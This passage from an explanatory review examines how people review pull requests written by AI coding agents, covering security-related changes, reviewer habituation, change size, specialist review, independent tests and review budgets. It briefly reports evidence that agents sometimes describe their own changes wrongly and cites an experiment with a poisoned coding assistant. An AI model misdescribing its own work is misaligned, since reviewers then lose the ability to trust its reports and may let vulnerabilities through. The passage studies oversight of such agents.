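These data come mostly from the first half of 2025, and review habits seem to have changed since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%.

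People take longer over changes that are openly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 such pull requests by AI agents in the AIDev dataset. These pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to resolve, compared with about 7 minutes for the agents' other pull requests, and drew more than twice as many comments. Projects merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the others.

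Most of the difference in merge rates disappears among pull requests of similar size, which the researchers judged by the length of the description. Projects merged about 85% of short and medium pull requests, whether or not they concerned security. Among the longest, they merged 53.4% of the security-related pull requests and 60.2% of the others.

Siddiq and colleagues identified security-related changes by searching titles and descriptions for security terms and then checking the results by hand. A vulnerability in an ordinary feature, such as the profile-updating code in Bappy and colleagues' study, could easily be among the changes not classed as security-related. People typically dealt with those changes in minutes.

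Some evidence suggests that more problems get through review when agents write the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests from early 2025 for 30 days. It found that 3.7% of agents' changes needed a later fix for a problem they had introduced, compared with 2.3% of human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. The count covers faults of any kind and excludes vulnerabilities that nobody noticed.

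### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. People left 22% fewer comments on particular lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

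The researchers think reviewers most likely approved more and commented less out of habit as their workload grew. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog. But the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved during those months, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, had less worrying results. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found that comments had not become less specific or less varied. Neither study tested whether reviewers missed more flaws.

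The rise in approvals is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that fewer changes now go unreviewed, because a project can review more of its agents' work while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy.

### Splitting work into smaller changes

Advice to keep changes small is based on observational evidence. Farrag cites a study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. Nachuma and Zibran found that projects were less likely to merge larger agent-written changes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix, though many commits can also indicate a difficult task. None of these studies tested whether splitting up an agent's work helps reviewers find vulnerabilities.

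Large changes will contain more flaws because they contain more code. Sakib and colleagues' models flagged 53.6% of pull requests with more than 1,000 lines, compared with 38.9% overall. Suppose every 100 lines have an independent 7% chance of containing a smell. A 1,000-line change then has a 52% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.93^{10}$). Splitting it into ten equal parts reduces the chance to 7% for each part, but the expected total number of smells stays the same. Splitting improves security only if reviewers catch more of those smells when they review smaller changes.

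Splitting a change into several pull requests can also hide a problem that spans them. One pull request might add a page that shows customer records and say that the permission check will come in the next. Each looks reasonable alone, but the page is open to everyone until the check is added, which may never happen. It is safer to put a feature and its protection in the same pull request.

### Specialists, independent tests and explanations

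A common recommendation is to have a security specialist review sensitive files, but no experiment covered here compared specialists with ordinary reviewers on AI-written changes. Some indirect evidence supports the recommendation. Before the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the task to two security engineers, and each found both flaws. Farrag also cites a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues in which parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. However, security specialists did no better than other developers in the experiment with a poisoned assistant, though they were writing code rather than reviewing it.

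A specialist can help only with the changes they are sent. A rule based on file names can flag changes to login code, build settings and the list of packages, but it would probably miss a new page that shows private data to the wrong person.

Having someone other than the agent write the tests is also only a recommendation. It is made because an agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in its tests, as Kimi-K3 seems to have done with its file-import service. Independent tests may matter more if reviewers rely on them. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written a change. If the agent wrote both, reviewers who do this would be relying on the agent's own interpretation of what the code should do.

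The most useful independent test is often a simple attempt to break a rule. For the profile-updating code, a tester could log in as one user and try to change another user's profile. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the agent's code, but someone has to think of the rule first. Having more tests is a poor goal in itself. Nachuma and Zibran found no significant link between adding tests and whether a change was merged after accounting for other factors, though they didn't measure whether the tests improved the code.

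Nobody seems to have tested whether asking the author to explain AI-written code exposes vulnerabilities. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, warn that developers can't always justify choices that an AI tool helped to make. If an author can't explain a permission check, the reviewer has good reason to look closer. But the author can paste in an explanation from the agent. Written explanations did not help people judge code in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes describe their own changes wrongly.

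A narrow question, such as "Which line stops me from editing your profile?", is harder to answer with general reassurance, and the reviewer can check the answer. Developers could also attach the request they gave the agent, which would show the reviewer which protections nobody asked for. When the request was available to Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants, 14 used it in their reviews.

### Spending limited review time

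All of these practices take time. A reviewer with ten hours a week for 40 pull requests has an average of 15 minutes for each. Spending an hour on each of five that affect logins, permissions or packages leaves less than nine minutes for each of the other 35. This makes sense only if most of the serious flaws are in those five rather than in ordinary features.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now do everything review is meant to achieve, faster and at a larger scale, so projects should stop requiring human review of routine changes. It would keep people involved in major design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements the agent has never seen.

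The last exception could cover a lot of code, since agents often leave out protections that nobody mentioned. A project can't reliably identify these changes in advance, because the missing requirement isn't in the pull request either. Someone who knows the rules has to look at each change at least long enough to consider what it could expose and to whom.
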